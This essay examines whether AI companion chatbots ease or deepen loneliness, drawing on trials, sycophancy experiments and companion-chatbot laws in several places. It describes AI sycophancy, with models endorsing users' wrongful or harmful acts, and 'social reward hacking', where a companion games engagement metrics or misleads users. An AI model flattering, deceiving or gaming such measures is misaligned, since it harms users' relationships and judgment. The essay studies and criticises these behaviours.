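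They also need to know what would have happened without the machine. Suppose the widower spent eight hours a week with other people before he got the robot, and five a year later. If similar men without robots also dropped to five hours, the robot probably didn't reduce his time with other people. If they dropped to three, it may even have helped him keep his friends. A randomised trial deals with this by assigning the machines by chance. In an observational study, people choose whether and how much to use the machine, so those who use it most may have differed from the rest before they started.

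A hedonist would also need to know how happy the widower is at the end of the year, because she counts the lost hours as a loss only if they leave him with a worse balance of pleasure and pain.

### Loneliness as a signal

Zohar, Bloom and Inzlicht (2026), in *Against frictionless AI*, explain how comfort could lead to less company. They compare loneliness to hunger and pain, which are unpleasant but tell people that something needs attention. Loneliness gets people to ring a friend they haven't seen for months, accept an invitation they would normally decline, and try harder in their existing relationships. If an artificial companion soothes the feeling, the lonely person has less reason to do any of this. Like Tiberius, the three psychologists value the friction between friends, partly because friends tell each other when they are wrong.

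Hedonists can accept this argument, since someone who numbs a broken ankle and keeps walking on it may have more pain in the end. But the argument gives them a reason to avoid the companion only if the companion's comfort eventually ends or is less than friends would have given.

*This too shall pass?*, a paper about lonely consumers, describes two opposite responses to loneliness. Some people try to restore their relationships or find a substitute for them, while others withdraw to protect themselves. Loneliness could therefore prompt some people to talk to a chatbot.

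The effect of a machine companion may also depend on how long someone has been lonely. According to *Opposing Association of Situational and Chronic Loneliness with Interpersonal Distance*, evolutionary theorists think that loneliness drives people to reconnect, but that chronic loneliness can make them guarded because other people seem unlikely to help. *Beyond clinical risk* describes a brain study in which craving for company activated the same regions as craving for food, except in severely lonely people. That comparison can't show whether their response weakened because they were lonely or was already weak before they became lonely. If the urge to reconnect does fade in people who have been lonely for years, a machine companion would have less of it to suppress in them than in a student who is homesick for a fortnight.

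### Where machines seem to help

Some of the best evidence of benefit comes from chatbots with a specific task. *Structured AI Dialogues Can Increase Happiness and Meaning in Life*, a working paper by Schöne, Salecha and colleagues, reports an experiment with 2,922 people. Four chatbots encouraged people to savour a good experience, express gratitude to a friend or relative, reflect on what gives their life meaning, or retell their life story as a hero's journey. Compared with a control chatbot, all four improved people's mood, life satisfaction and sense of meaning, and reduced anxiety and depressed mood. People who were very anxious or depressed at the start benefited too.

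The control group also talked to a chatbot, so chatting alone can't explain the gains. They probably came from the exercises, which a workbook or a good friend might also have prompted. With nearly 3,000 people, even a small improvement would be statistically detectable, so the result doesn't imply a large one. Schöne and colleagues claim only short-term gains and warn that their results don't apply to all emotional support from AI.

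The chatbots also seem to have encouraged users to turn to other people. The gratitude exercise concerned a particular person in the user's life, and the conversations made people more interested in seeing a human therapist, including some who had previously been unwilling. That interest may not lead to an appointment, but if the chatbots were replacing human help, we would expect interest in it to fall.

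Companions that offer open-ended company are harder to assess. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, explains that earlier research mostly interviewed people who already used a companion app. That sample is biased because people who get nothing from an app tend to delete it. The ElliQ developers' figure that 97% of users feel less lonely has the same problem. De Freitas and colleagues ran what they believe was the first causal test of whether typical AI companions reduce loneliness, and concluded that they do.

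Robotic pets have a poorer record on loneliness. De Freitas and colleagues cite a meta-analysis, which pools results from many studies, in which the greatest reductions followed good one-to-one contact with another person. Neither robot pets nor animal therapy significantly reduced loneliness. A meta-analysis can miss a modest benefit, though, especially when there are few trials to pool.

We learn little from this about Paro's value in dementia care, because a carer who gives someone the robotic seal may be more concerned with calming them than with their loneliness. A useful trial for a woman like Ruth, who asks every evening when her dead husband will be home, would measure distress and enjoyment and compare the seal with an ordinary soft toy and with a visitor. If the toy calmed her just as well, the seal's movements and noises would be adding nothing. If the visitor did much better,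 a home that bought seals and cut visiting hours would be replacing something she needed.

### A chatbot or a stranger

In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 296 first-semester university students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks. One group texted a first-year student they didn't know, and another chatted with "Sam", a chatbot that listened, validated their feelings and checked in on them. The third group wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Everyone answered a standard loneliness questionnaire before the trial and again on day 15.

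Only the students who texted another student became less lonely. Their loneliness fell by about 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Chatting with Sam, the chatbot, was no better for loneliness than writing in the journal. But students were in a less negative mood after talking to Sam than after writing in the journal, according to the university's own account, UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026).

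The chatbot gave some comfort but didn't make anyone less lonely two weeks later. The trial gives no sign that Sam's users saw less of other people, so it doesn't show that the chatbot replaced human company. They don't seem to have become dependent on it either. When the study ended, the students most likely to continue were those who had been texting a person, not Sam's users.

The human partner had one large advantage in the comparison, because a fellow first-year can become a friend and meet for coffee. Some of the 9% may have come from that prospect rather than the texting. This hardly matters to a university choosing between a chatbot and a pairing scheme, but it matters more to anyone who wants to know what a conversation with a person provides that a conversation with a machine doesn't.

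Li suggests that students texting Sam lacked the chance to give something back. Sam's messages expressed more empathy than the human partners' did, but students were more likely to return empathy to a person. This fits Lott and Hasselberger's argument that a chatbot has no good of its own for its user to care about. The psychologist Nicholas Epley, quoted in Fortune (2026), explains it slightly differently, saying that a chatbot can't provide "that sense of being known by another person". Li's trial can't separate these explanations, because the students who texted a person could both give support and be known.

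*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes a longer trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or human relationships. Four weeks after the study, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. Without the word-game group, researchers could easily have taken people's continued chatting as a sign of dependence.

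These results are a problem for the argument that companions relieve loneliness so well that people stop seeking company, because the people who used a chatbot stayed about as lonely as the comparison groups. Critics can instead argue that chatbots fail to relieve loneliness, but they can't make both arguments about the same people at the same time. A weaker version of the first argument is still possible, because Sam did improve students' mood after a conversation. Someone who feels better for an evening may not call a friend that evening, even if they are just as lonely after two weeks.

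### A chatbot that takes your side

Comfort can also reduce human contact by making people less willing to mend quarrels. Suppose the widower has shouted at his brother on the phone and asks his robot whether he was right. If the robot says yes, he goes to bed in a better mood, but he may not ring to apologise.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Science, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues first measured how often 11 language models approve of what their users do, using three sets of messages. The first set was 3,027 requests for general advice. Human respondents had endorsed the person's action in 39% of these, and the models' rate was 48% higher. The second set was 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them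 51% of the time. The third set was 6,560 statements about harmful, dishonest or illegal acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. The models endorsed 47% of these.

Cheng and colleagues report that, on average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This seems to be a gap in percentage points. The 49 is the average of 48, 51 and 47, and the human rate for the Reddit posts was zero, so a relative increase can't be calculated for them. If the figure is in percentage points, the models endorsed about 87% of the actions in the general advice questions, and the difference is larger than it sounds. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* instead took the figure to mean that a chatbot is 49% more likely than a human to affirm someone.

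The figures are also less alarming because they leave out replies that neither clearly approved nor clearly disapproved. A typical model took a clear position on only about 1,400 of the 6,560 statements about harmful acts, so it endorsed roughly one in ten of all the statements. Several of the models, including GPT-4o, are now old, and the main chatbots have probably become less flattering since.

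The same paper reports three experiments, with 2,405 people in total, on how this approval affects the people who receive it. In two of them, participants imagined being someone the Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, participants talked with a chatbot for eight turns about a conflict from their own lives. The table shows how people who got approval differed from people who got disapproval.

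| Experiment | Participants | Conviction of being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, reply said to come from a human or an AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

In the live chats, these percentages amount to about one point and half a point on a seven-point scale. The effects were smaller than in the imagined conflicts, perhaps because people already had firm opinions about their own quarrels. Participants also wrote letters to the other person, and 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

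Even so, people rated the approving replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and trusted the approving chatbot more. In the live chats, they were also 13% more likely to say they would use it again. The widower would probably rate his robot higher, too, if it took his side.

The tone of the reply made no detectable difference to people's conviction or their willingness to make amends, so a chatbot that approves in a flat, machine-like style may do as much harm as a warm one. People trusted the advice less when the researchers told them that an AI, rather than a person, had written it, but it influenced them just as much. A label reminding the widower that he is talking to a machine would therefore do little to protect him. Approval had a stronger effect on people who saw its source as objective, and many participants described a chatbot as fair or honest when it was only echoing them.

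One possible explanation is that the approving replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often. A robot could comfort the widower and still ask how his brother might have felt.

The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral group because, Cheng and colleagues explain, people tended to read "neutral" replies as approval. We therefore can't tell how much of the difference came from approval making people more stubborn and how much from criticism making them more conciliatory. The results show that a critical chatbot leaves people readier to apologise than an approving one does. Without a group that discussed its conflict with nobody, they don't show that the approving chatbot leaves people worse than no discussion would.

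The experiments also measured what people intended to do after one conversation, not whether they apologised. In the live chats, the researchers heard only one side of each quarrel. Some people who were unwilling to make amends may have had nothing to apologise for, and a woman who stops apologising to a bullying partner is probably better off. Cheng says in a Stanford news report (Stanford, 2026) that she worries people will lose the skills to handle difficult social situations. A single conversation can't show this, because such a loss would take months or years.

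Shaoshuai Meng, a biologist at Peking University, replied in a letter to Science, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, accepting that the experiments had established a causal effect but questioning the human comparison. According to Simanaitis (2026), in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, Meng pointed out that people flatter each other too, and that highly rated online comments may not resemble what people hear in ordinary life. An old friend of the widower might well take his side against his brother. Meng also warned that reducing sycophancy could make AI seem less empathetic and less pleasant to use.

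In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues agreed that no single group of people is the right comparison, because people use the same system as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They defended strangers with no stake in the conflict as a reasonable choice, since many people expect a chatbot to be neutral. They had also got similar results using paid online workers. They said it is still an open question whether the models would differ more or less from a user's friends than from strangers.

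Meng's objection to the 49% figure is a good one, but it doesn't apply to the three experiments, which compared one reply with another. The replies had the same effect whoever people thought had written them. If friends flatter as much as chatbots do, we have reason to want better advice from both.

### Four weeks of friendly conversation

A single conversation can't show what happens once the novelty wears off. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) followed 2,028 British adults who talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*). Another 1,506 people had one conversation and returned a month later.

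The researchers varied how much the chatbot acted like a friend by adjusting the internal activity of the language model Llama-3.1-70B, a method called steering. They made five versions, from cold and formal to one that joked, claimed feelings and experiences, and showed an interest in getting to know the user. They randomly assigned each person a version and a topic, either emotional matters or British politics.

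After each conversation, people rated the chatbot on scales from 0 to 100. In the first session, they found the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people found the friendly versions less engaging than before and the cold ones more so. People preferred a moderately friendly chatbot to the friendliest one.

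Attachment didn't fade in the same way. People who talked to the friendlier versions were sadder when conversations ended, by about 6 points, and their sadness grew faster over the month. They relied on the chatbot slightly more and felt better understood by it, though that feeling weakened over time. They also became more inclined to seek AI companionship. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation of "wanting" from "liking", which psychologists also see in some addictions. Four weeks of conversation had no discernible benefit for people's psychological or social health.

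The comparison with addiction needs some care. Most of the growth in sadness came in the final week, when people knew they were about to lose the chatbot, and people are often a little sad when something ends. An increase of a few points on a 100-point scale is also much milder than being unable to stop. But the result suggests that ratings from first conversations, which developers often use for training, exaggerate how much people will enjoy a friendly machine after a month.

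This result should also worry hedonists. If someone keeps returning to a companion she enjoys less and less, she may be passing up something more pleasant, and a hedonist can object to that without mentioning friendship or truth. The simplest desire theory has more trouble objecting, because she wants to talk to the companion and does. A desire theorist would have to ask whether she would still want this on reflection.

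In another four-week trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), Cathy Fang and colleagues collected more than 300,000 messages from 981 people. They examined how loneliness, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use are connected. They stress that the effects can vary with a person's character, their reasons for using a chatbot and how much they already socialise.

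*Emotional AI and the rise of pseudo-intimacy*, a review, reports that longer studies have linked heavy chatbot use with growing loneliness, more dependence and less socialising, but calls these findings preliminary. Even in a randomised trial, such a link doesn't show that heavy use caused these changes unless the amount of use was itself randomly assigned. Someone having a bad month may talk to the chatbot more because she is lonely.

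### A year on Character.AI

The longest of these studies, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, an app on which people talk to fictional characters, and surveyed 439 of them again an average of 12 months later. It measured how much the chatbots were part of people's daily lives, and how much people used them for companionship and confided in them.

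Among the 331 people still using chatbots a year later, the number who described the relationship in terms of companionship had risen from 173 to 217. Those who used chatbots most intensively at the start were the most likely to be using them for companionship and confiding in them at the end. But 108 of the 439 people, about a quarter, had stopped using chatbots altogether.

At the second survey, people who used chatbots more intensively spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others reported lower well-being. We would expect this pattern if chatbots replaced human company, but the effect was small. One standard deviation (a measure of how much people vary) more of intensive chatbot use went with 0.17 standard deviations less time with others, and one standard deviation less time with others went with well-being about 0.14 standard deviations lower. Multiplying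 the two gives a difference in well-being of about 0.02 standard deviations, which would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 49th.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that reduced human contact mainly explains the link between chatbot use and lower well-being. Their figures don't support this very well. After accounting for human contact, they estimated a direct link of 0.06, about three times as large as the indirect link through reduced contact. The direct link was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, but that doesn't mean it was smaller than the indirect one.

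A more serious problem is that the study doesn't establish the order of events. The researchers asked about time with other people only in the second survey, so they don't know whether anyone's human contact had fallen. A woman who moved to a new city, lost touch with her friends and then started talking to Character.AI would show the same pattern as a woman who started with the chatbot and then neglected her friends. Zhang and colleagues accounted for how well people were doing at the start, which rules out some explanations of this kind but not this one.

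Nearly two thirds of the original participants also dropped out, most often because they had left the website that recruited them. Those who returned had used chatbots less intensively and had lower well-being at the start than those who dropped out. The researchers corrected for these differences statistically but couldn't correct for differences they hadn't measured.

Chatbots did little for people's loneliness or social health over the two to four weeks of the trials by Li's and Kirk's teams and the comparison with word games. The year-long study can't separate cause from effect. Displacement could still be real but take longer than a month to appear, as one would expect if friendships fade slowly.

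### People with nobody to ring

Almost everyone in these trials had other people to turn to. Li's participants were surrounded by other first-years. Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, says AI companions could still be valuable for more isolated people, such as elderly adults. For them, talking to a chatbot may be better than spending the evening alone, even if it helps less than talking to a fellow student did in the study.

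Zohar and colleagues make the same exception, although they generally criticise companions. They say it would be cruel to deny one to an 85-year-old widow without family or friends, or to someone whose disability confines them to their home. Loneliness isn't useful as a prompt to seek company when people have no way of finding it. The psychologists worry much more about adolescents, who are still learning how to make friends and need someone to tell them when they go wrong.

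In *What's Wrong with Having an AI Friend?* (Nautilus, 2025), Bloom describes an 80-year-old with dementia whose family doesn't visit because of it. He says a chatbot would talk to the person for hours, however often they repeated themselves, and that this "would add so much happiness to the world". He also thinks people lose something of intrinsic value when they deal with a machine that isn't conscious. These views are consistent because the person in his example has no human conversation to lose.

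Few people are that isolated, and a lonely person's alternatives to a machine can change. Margaret, the friend who rings the widower Henry every evening, might ring less often if he had a robot and sounded cheerful. Henry would lose company without having turned anyone away. Zhang and colleagues raise a related concern, that someone who gives time to a machine companion also deprives family and friends of company. But they and the other researchers questioned only users, so their studies don't show whether a machine's comfort leads relatives to visit less.

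## What should companion systems aim at, and what do current rules require?

Companies that make companion systems can't wait for better evidence about the systems' effects before choosing an aim, because every system they train already has one. The maker of the widower's robot could choose among at least five aims. The table assumes that the widower asks the robot on Friday whether his daughter is coming on Sunday, and that she has cancelled.

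| Aim | What the robot tells him | A possible signal of success | How a system could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure over the long run | Usually the truth, but a lie if he would never find out and nothing true would cheer him up | His mood at random moments over several years | Keep him distracted |
| Informed preferences | Whatever he would choose to hear if he understood his whole situation | Whether he still approves after seeing his daughter's message | Choose which facts he sees |
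| His own values | The truth, if he has said he wants it, and a reminder that he meant to ring her more often | His progress towards goals he set himself | Steer him towards easy goals |
| Goods on an objective list | The truth, and that he should invite the neighbour | Hours spent with friends and family | Arrange visits that nobody enjoys |
| Comfort, subject to a rule of honesty | That she has cancelled, said kindly, with an offer of a quiz | His ratings, counting only answers that pass a check against the stored facts | Mislead him with true statements |

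A hedonist who wanted the widower to have as much pleasure as possible over his remaining years would not reward Friday's smile. She might use the U-index, a measure described by Gabriel and colleagues, which records how much of their time people spend in an unpleasant state. If the truth gives him three unpleasant hours on Friday and the lie gives him four on Sunday, the truth scores better, but the lie does if the story about the flat tyre cuts Sunday's disappointment to two hours. A robot that kept him dozing in front of the television would get a perfect score, because the index counts only unpleasant hours.

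Informed preferences are harder to identify. A man who knew all the facts would already know that his daughter had cancelled, so the robot has to guess what he would want it to tell his less informed self. Its maker could show him the message on Monday and ask whether he was glad of Friday's answer. That is a better test than a thumbs-up on Friday, but people also adapt to the systems they use. Gabriel and colleagues cite a study in which people using deliberately worsened versions of a search engine succeeded just as often because they changed how they searched, so their success rate did not reveal the fault. A widower who has learned to expect little from Sundays might likewise approve of almost any answer.

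To serve his own values, the robot has to rely on what he has said he cares about. He might have told it that he wants to stay close to his daughter, keep playing cards and be told bad news plainly. This approach works badly for people who have never thought about what they value. Gabriel and colleagues point out that some users have no strong preferences and others lack the words to express theirs.

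A robot that promotes goods on an objective list should encourage friendship even when its user would rather watch snooker. Visits are easy to count, but the count doesn't show whether a daughter comes because she wants to or because the robot kept reminding her.

The rule of honesty forbids a lie however much comfort it would bring. Under the penalty for falsehood discussed earlier, the robot could still lie if the comfort earned enough points to outweigh the penalty. The rule also has to cover misleading truths, or the robot will go back to suggesting photographs. Honesty alone would not stop the robot from replacing his card games.

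No single aim keeps a companion system from both misleading users and replacing their relationships with other people. The most promising approach seems to be to make honesty a fixed requirement and train the system to serve the user's own values, allowing comfort when it is consistent with both. The maker could track the user's mood and hours with other people as warning signs without rewarding the system for either. Training gives the system no direct incentive to distort measures that aren't rewarded, but they can still become misleading if managers use them to decide which version to release.

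### Why a hedonist might not aim at pleasure

In his *Autobiography* (1873), John Stuart Mill recalled a long depression in his youth, after which he concluded that people become happy by caring about something other than their own happiness, such as the happiness of others or an art. "Ask yourself whether you are happy," he wrote, "and you cease to be so." Henry Sidgwick, another utilitarian philosopher, called this the "paradox of hedonism" in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874).

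Much of the fun of a card game depends on wanting to win, and a player who keeps checking how much he is enjoying himself stops following the cards. Sidgwick thought a sensible hedonist would enjoy herself more by putting the goal of pleasure partly out of sight and taking up other pursuits for their own sake.

The paradox of hedonism applies less directly to a robot, because it concerns people who pursue their own pleasure and the robot pursues the widower's. A good host aims at her guests' enjoyment and often succeeds. But a robot that asks the widower to rate his mood every hour makes him ask himself Mill's question, whether he is happy. And a robot that learns only from momentary pleasure will steer him away from anything that is tiresome at first. If he takes up bridge, he may be mostly confused for the first six weeks, so the robot would suggest a quiz every evening instead.

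So a hedonist has a practical reason to build a robot that helps him with his bridge, his daughter and his garden, and asks about his mood only now and then. It would behave much like a robot built to serve his values.

The paradox is a claim about how to get pleasure, and it gives no reason to think that friendship or bridge is good in itself. If a machine could reliably give the hedonist more lifelong pleasure by direct means, he would have to prefer it, and the two designers would still disagree. The paradox also applies more to some pleasures than others, since a person can enjoy a hot bath while thinking about it.

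### What researchers have proposed

*Machine Love* (Lehman, 2023) uses a small simulation to show how a reward for engagement can go wrong. A simulated person wanders around a grid looking for squares that meet his needs. The needs come from the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy, which runs from shelter and safety through belonging and esteem to fulfilling one's potential. Each square has a salience (how strongly it attracts him) and a replenishment rate (how quickly it meets the need). He works on his lowest unmet need and goes to the most salient square he remembers for it.

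Lehman then added squares for belonging that were very attractive but met the need slowly. The simulated person spent longer on them and had less time for his higher needs. On average he met fewer needs, and the slower the squares worked, the fewer he met.

In a second experiment, an optimisation program redesigned the grid. When it maximised engagement, it produced many attractive squares that barely satisfied him. When it maximised the needs he met, his engagement rose too. Under the first goal, engagement and met needs also rose together for a while before diverging. So if a company's customers use its companion more and feel better in the early months, the company can't tell from those figures which goal it is serving.

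Much of the simulation's result follows from its assumption that the person never learns that an attractive square is disappointing. Real people sometimes do learn that an attractive option disappoints them, as in the four-week British trial, where people gradually found the friendlier chatbots less engaging.

Lehman's remedy is a practical kind of love that doesn't require a machine to feel or pretend anything. He takes four principles from the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm: care for a person's growth, responsibility (being able and ready to respond), respect for the person's own way of developing, and ever deeper knowledge of them. For the widower's robot, care might mean noticing that he has missed cards twice. Responsibility would require giving him a way to say that he regrets last night's three hours of quizzes, which a thumbs-up button doesn't offer. Lehman would rather have technology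 connect lonely people with each other than give each an AI companion.

He also checked whether a language model could apply such ideas. Given a written account of the simulated person's actions, an OpenAI model could roughly infer whether that person was growing. This is an encouraging first step, but real people, unlike a simulated person on a grid, have privacy and pride, and may pretend to be fine.

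In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) worry about what they call "social reward hacking", in which a system uses social cues to shape what a person wants and believes. This earns the system short-term rewards, such as longer conversations, at the expense of the person's long-term well-being. They argue that designers can't treat a user's wishes as a fixed target, because the relationship changes both what the user wants and how the user judges the system.

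They describe three conflicts within the user. He has to weigh his present wishes against his future interests, keep making his own choices while a system he is fond of influences them, and find room for both the machine and other people. They connect these conflicts with the psychological needs for competence, autonomy and relatedness (feeling connected to others).

Kirk and colleagues' most concrete proposal is "friction by design", which means adding small obstacles to relying on the machine. If the widower asks the robot to write his daughter's birthday message, it could first ask what he would like to say. They also want systems to show users worrying patterns early, so that users can decide whether they approve. The robot could tell him that he spent 20 of the last 30 evenings with it and went out on two. That seems better than friction for a housebound man, because an obstacle may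 only make his evening duller.

Gabriel and colleagues recommend that developers state which idea of well-being they are using, involve psychologists and different groups of users in choosing the measures, and keep monitoring the results after release. Developers can start with many proxies and revise them, to avoid relying on one poor one. Assistants could also offer several plans with different trade-offs and let the user choose. On Friday, the robot might offer to ring the daughter, ring the neighbour or put on a film.

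Companies have adopted the simpler ideas first. OpenAI added reminders to take a break during long ChatGPT sessions in August 2025, and it now tests new models for emotional reliance. The researchers who made chatbots warmer or trained them on simulated ratings also tried or suggested several remedies to apply during training. The more ambitious proposals would require rewarding a system for how its user's life is going six months later, and none of these measures does that.

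### Who decides what is good for him?

A critic could object that this is paternalistic. The widower is an adult who has had a hard year and wants comfort in the evening. If his robot cuts the quiz short because company would be better for him, the maker has imposed its own view of a good life on him. Older people have good reason to resent this, since others already make many decisions for them. Lehman warns that a system that optimises for someone's well-being could rely on wrong information about it, or could undermine the person's competence and autonomy.

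One correct reply is that no design is neutral. A robot that learns from smiles is also built on a view of what matters, and its owner is less likely to notice it. But some designs are still more intrusive than others, since a robot that does what a man asks usually interferes with him less than one that refuses.

A better reply separates comfort from lies. When he asks about Sunday, an honest answer lets him decide what to do about it, whereas a lie is paternalistic because it takes that decision away to protect his feelings. The objection therefore has little force against a rule of honesty, but much more against a robot that limits his quizzes.

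A person can also have conflicting wishes. Knox and colleagues give the example of a robot handing a cigarette to someone who wants one now but also wants to stop smoking. Refusing could serve the smoker's wish to quit, but the robot needs evidence that he has that wish. A designer's assumption that every lonely man secretly wants to join a club is not evidence that a particular man does.

The most direct solution is to let him choose in advance. When he sets up the robot, it could ask whether to pass on bad news at once, in the morning, or only when he asks. It could also ask whether he wants a reminder after missing cards, and whether he ever wants it to suggest ending a conversation. He could then turn down all the advice and keep the quizzes. If the robot also offered lies as a setting, he could no longer trust good news, as described earlier.

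Choosing in advance has its own problems. Many people never change a default setting, so the maker still decides for them. A persuasive companion could also talk the man out of his choice, as the assistant in Carroll's example soothes Alice back to fast food. The maker could reduce that risk by keeping the settings outside the conversation and never rewarding the robot for a change in them. If he asks at midnight to switch off the reminders about cards, the change could take effect the next morning. For most settings even this delay would be too long, because he is entitled to change his mind about how he spends his evenings.

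Gabriel and colleagues take no position on whether assistants should actively raise people's well-being or only avoid harming it. Aiming only to avoid harm gives a company less licence to interfere. But someone still has to choose for people who can't, such as Ruth. Lawmakers have so far concentrated on children, another group for whom most people accept some paternalism.

### What developers tell their models to do

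The largest developers now publish rules for how their models should behave. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic tells the model not to flatter people or try to increase their engagement or reliance. Anthropic accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, which is close to the informed-preferences aim. Claude may give emotional support to someone who seeks it, while showing that it cares about the person having other support. Anthropic also warns against paternalism and moralising.

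Its rule on honesty is stricter than most people's. Claude should not tell even white lies, such as praising an unwelcome gift, or create false impressions through technically true statements or selective emphasis. Claude may still be kind in choosing which true things to emphasise. The rule would therefore forbid the trick with the photographs but allow telling the widower gently.

In its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models not to be sycophantic and treats deliberately leaving out important information as a form of lying. In October 2025 it added a section telling models to support people's ties to the wider world and not to encourage isolation or emotional reliance.

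Not every maker has seen attachment as a problem. Kirk and colleagues quote Replika's chief executive asking "how can you not fall in love with that?" about a companion that is always there and never criticises.

Both documents describe intended behaviour, and a model can fall short of it. They also guide the model's behaviour more than the company's business decisions. Under Anthropic's rule, Claude should not pursue engagement, but a company can apply such a rule in every conversation and still choose between two versions of its product by comparing how often people return.

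### What the law requires

Early companion laws mostly concern disclosure and emergencies. California's first, *Senate Bill No. 243* (LegiScan, 2025), was signed in October 2025. It requires operators to disclose that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. The widower knows that the lamp-headed device on his table isn't a person, so he would get no notice.

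An earlier version of California's companion chatbot law went further. According to a state Senate analysis, it would have required reasonable steps to stop companions from encouraging "increased engagement, usage, or response rates" or giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do. The clause was still in the bill when it reached an Assembly committee, but it is not in the enacted law. It would have addressed engagement directly, at least in how the chatbot behaved towards its users.

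New York's first companion law is similar but covers everyone. It requires a companion to have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring people to help (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025). The operator must also tell users that they are not communicating with a human, both at the start of an interaction (once a day is enough) and at least every three hours if it continues (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702*, 2025). Cheng's experiments suggest that such notices do little against flattery.

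In September 2026, California replaced its rules for minors with Adam's Law. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the text. Operators that allow users under 18 must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from using excessive flattery, encouraging reliance on it for emotional support, or claiming to have emotions. The chatbot must not discourage breaks or claim a special understanding of the child. By default, it must keep no lasting memory of conversations, with some exceptions for older teenagers, and must stop after one hour of continuous use or two hours in a day. Only a parent can change these defaults.

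National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* reports that most of these duties begin on 1 July 2027, that independent audits will follow, and that each intentional violation carries a penalty of up to $15,000 per affected child. A separate California law, described in Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws*, imposes a four-year ban on toys with chatbots for children under 16.

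Adam's Law governs behaviour and design as well as disclosure, but it sets no training objective. A company could still reward long conversations in training, as long as it took reasonable measures against the listed behaviour and kept to the time limits. A privacy clause could restrict training on children's conversations, because it allows operators to use a child's personal information only for a few purposes, such as providing the service and keeping it safe.

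The protections may also affect adults, because an operator that doesn't determine its users' ages has to apply them to everyone. An 80-year-old using such an app would have a companion that forgot him every evening and stopped after two hours, unless the operator learned that he was an adult.

New York went further with a law signed on 28 October 2026, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. For users under 18, it prohibits flattery and output that could make them believe a chatbot "is human, alive, or experiences human emotions" or has a personal relationship with them (Khaleej Times, *New York passes law restricting minors' use of AI chatbots*, 2026). El Cronista's *NY bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids* adds that chatbots may not ask unprompted emotional questions or bring up a child's health from past chats, and that the rules cover anyone the company hasn't confirmed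 to be an adult. Sandra Cota's ElliQ remembered a sore back and asked about it, which the rules would prohibit with a child.

The example shows how hard it is to ban manipulation without banning kindness. Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* quotes Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, who says the wording leaves it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Like Adam's Law, New York's new law regulates what the chatbot does. El Cronista reports that, under the New York law, courts may also order companies to delete models trained on unlawfully collected data.

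The European Union's AI Act protects adults as well as children. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The lie about Sunday is deceptive, and it stops the widower from inviting his neighbour, but a missed lunch is unlikely to count as significant harm. The case would be much stronger if a companion talked him out of seeing a doctor. Article 5 doesn't prohibit training for satisfaction, but a company can't use that aim as an excuse, because the ban applies whether the distortion is the system's objective or only its effect.

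China's regulator came closest to regulating what companion systems aim at. Its rules on human-like AI services have been in force since 15 July 2026. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 prohibited providers from designing services with the goal of replacing social interaction, controlling users' psychology or inducing dependence. It also barred services that imitate an older user's relatives, so a robot could not have comforted the widower in his daughter's voice. A ban on design goals addresses hedonic substitution more directly than any notice could, but it is hard to enforce because a company that rewards its robot for long conversations can always say its goal is to keep lonely people company.
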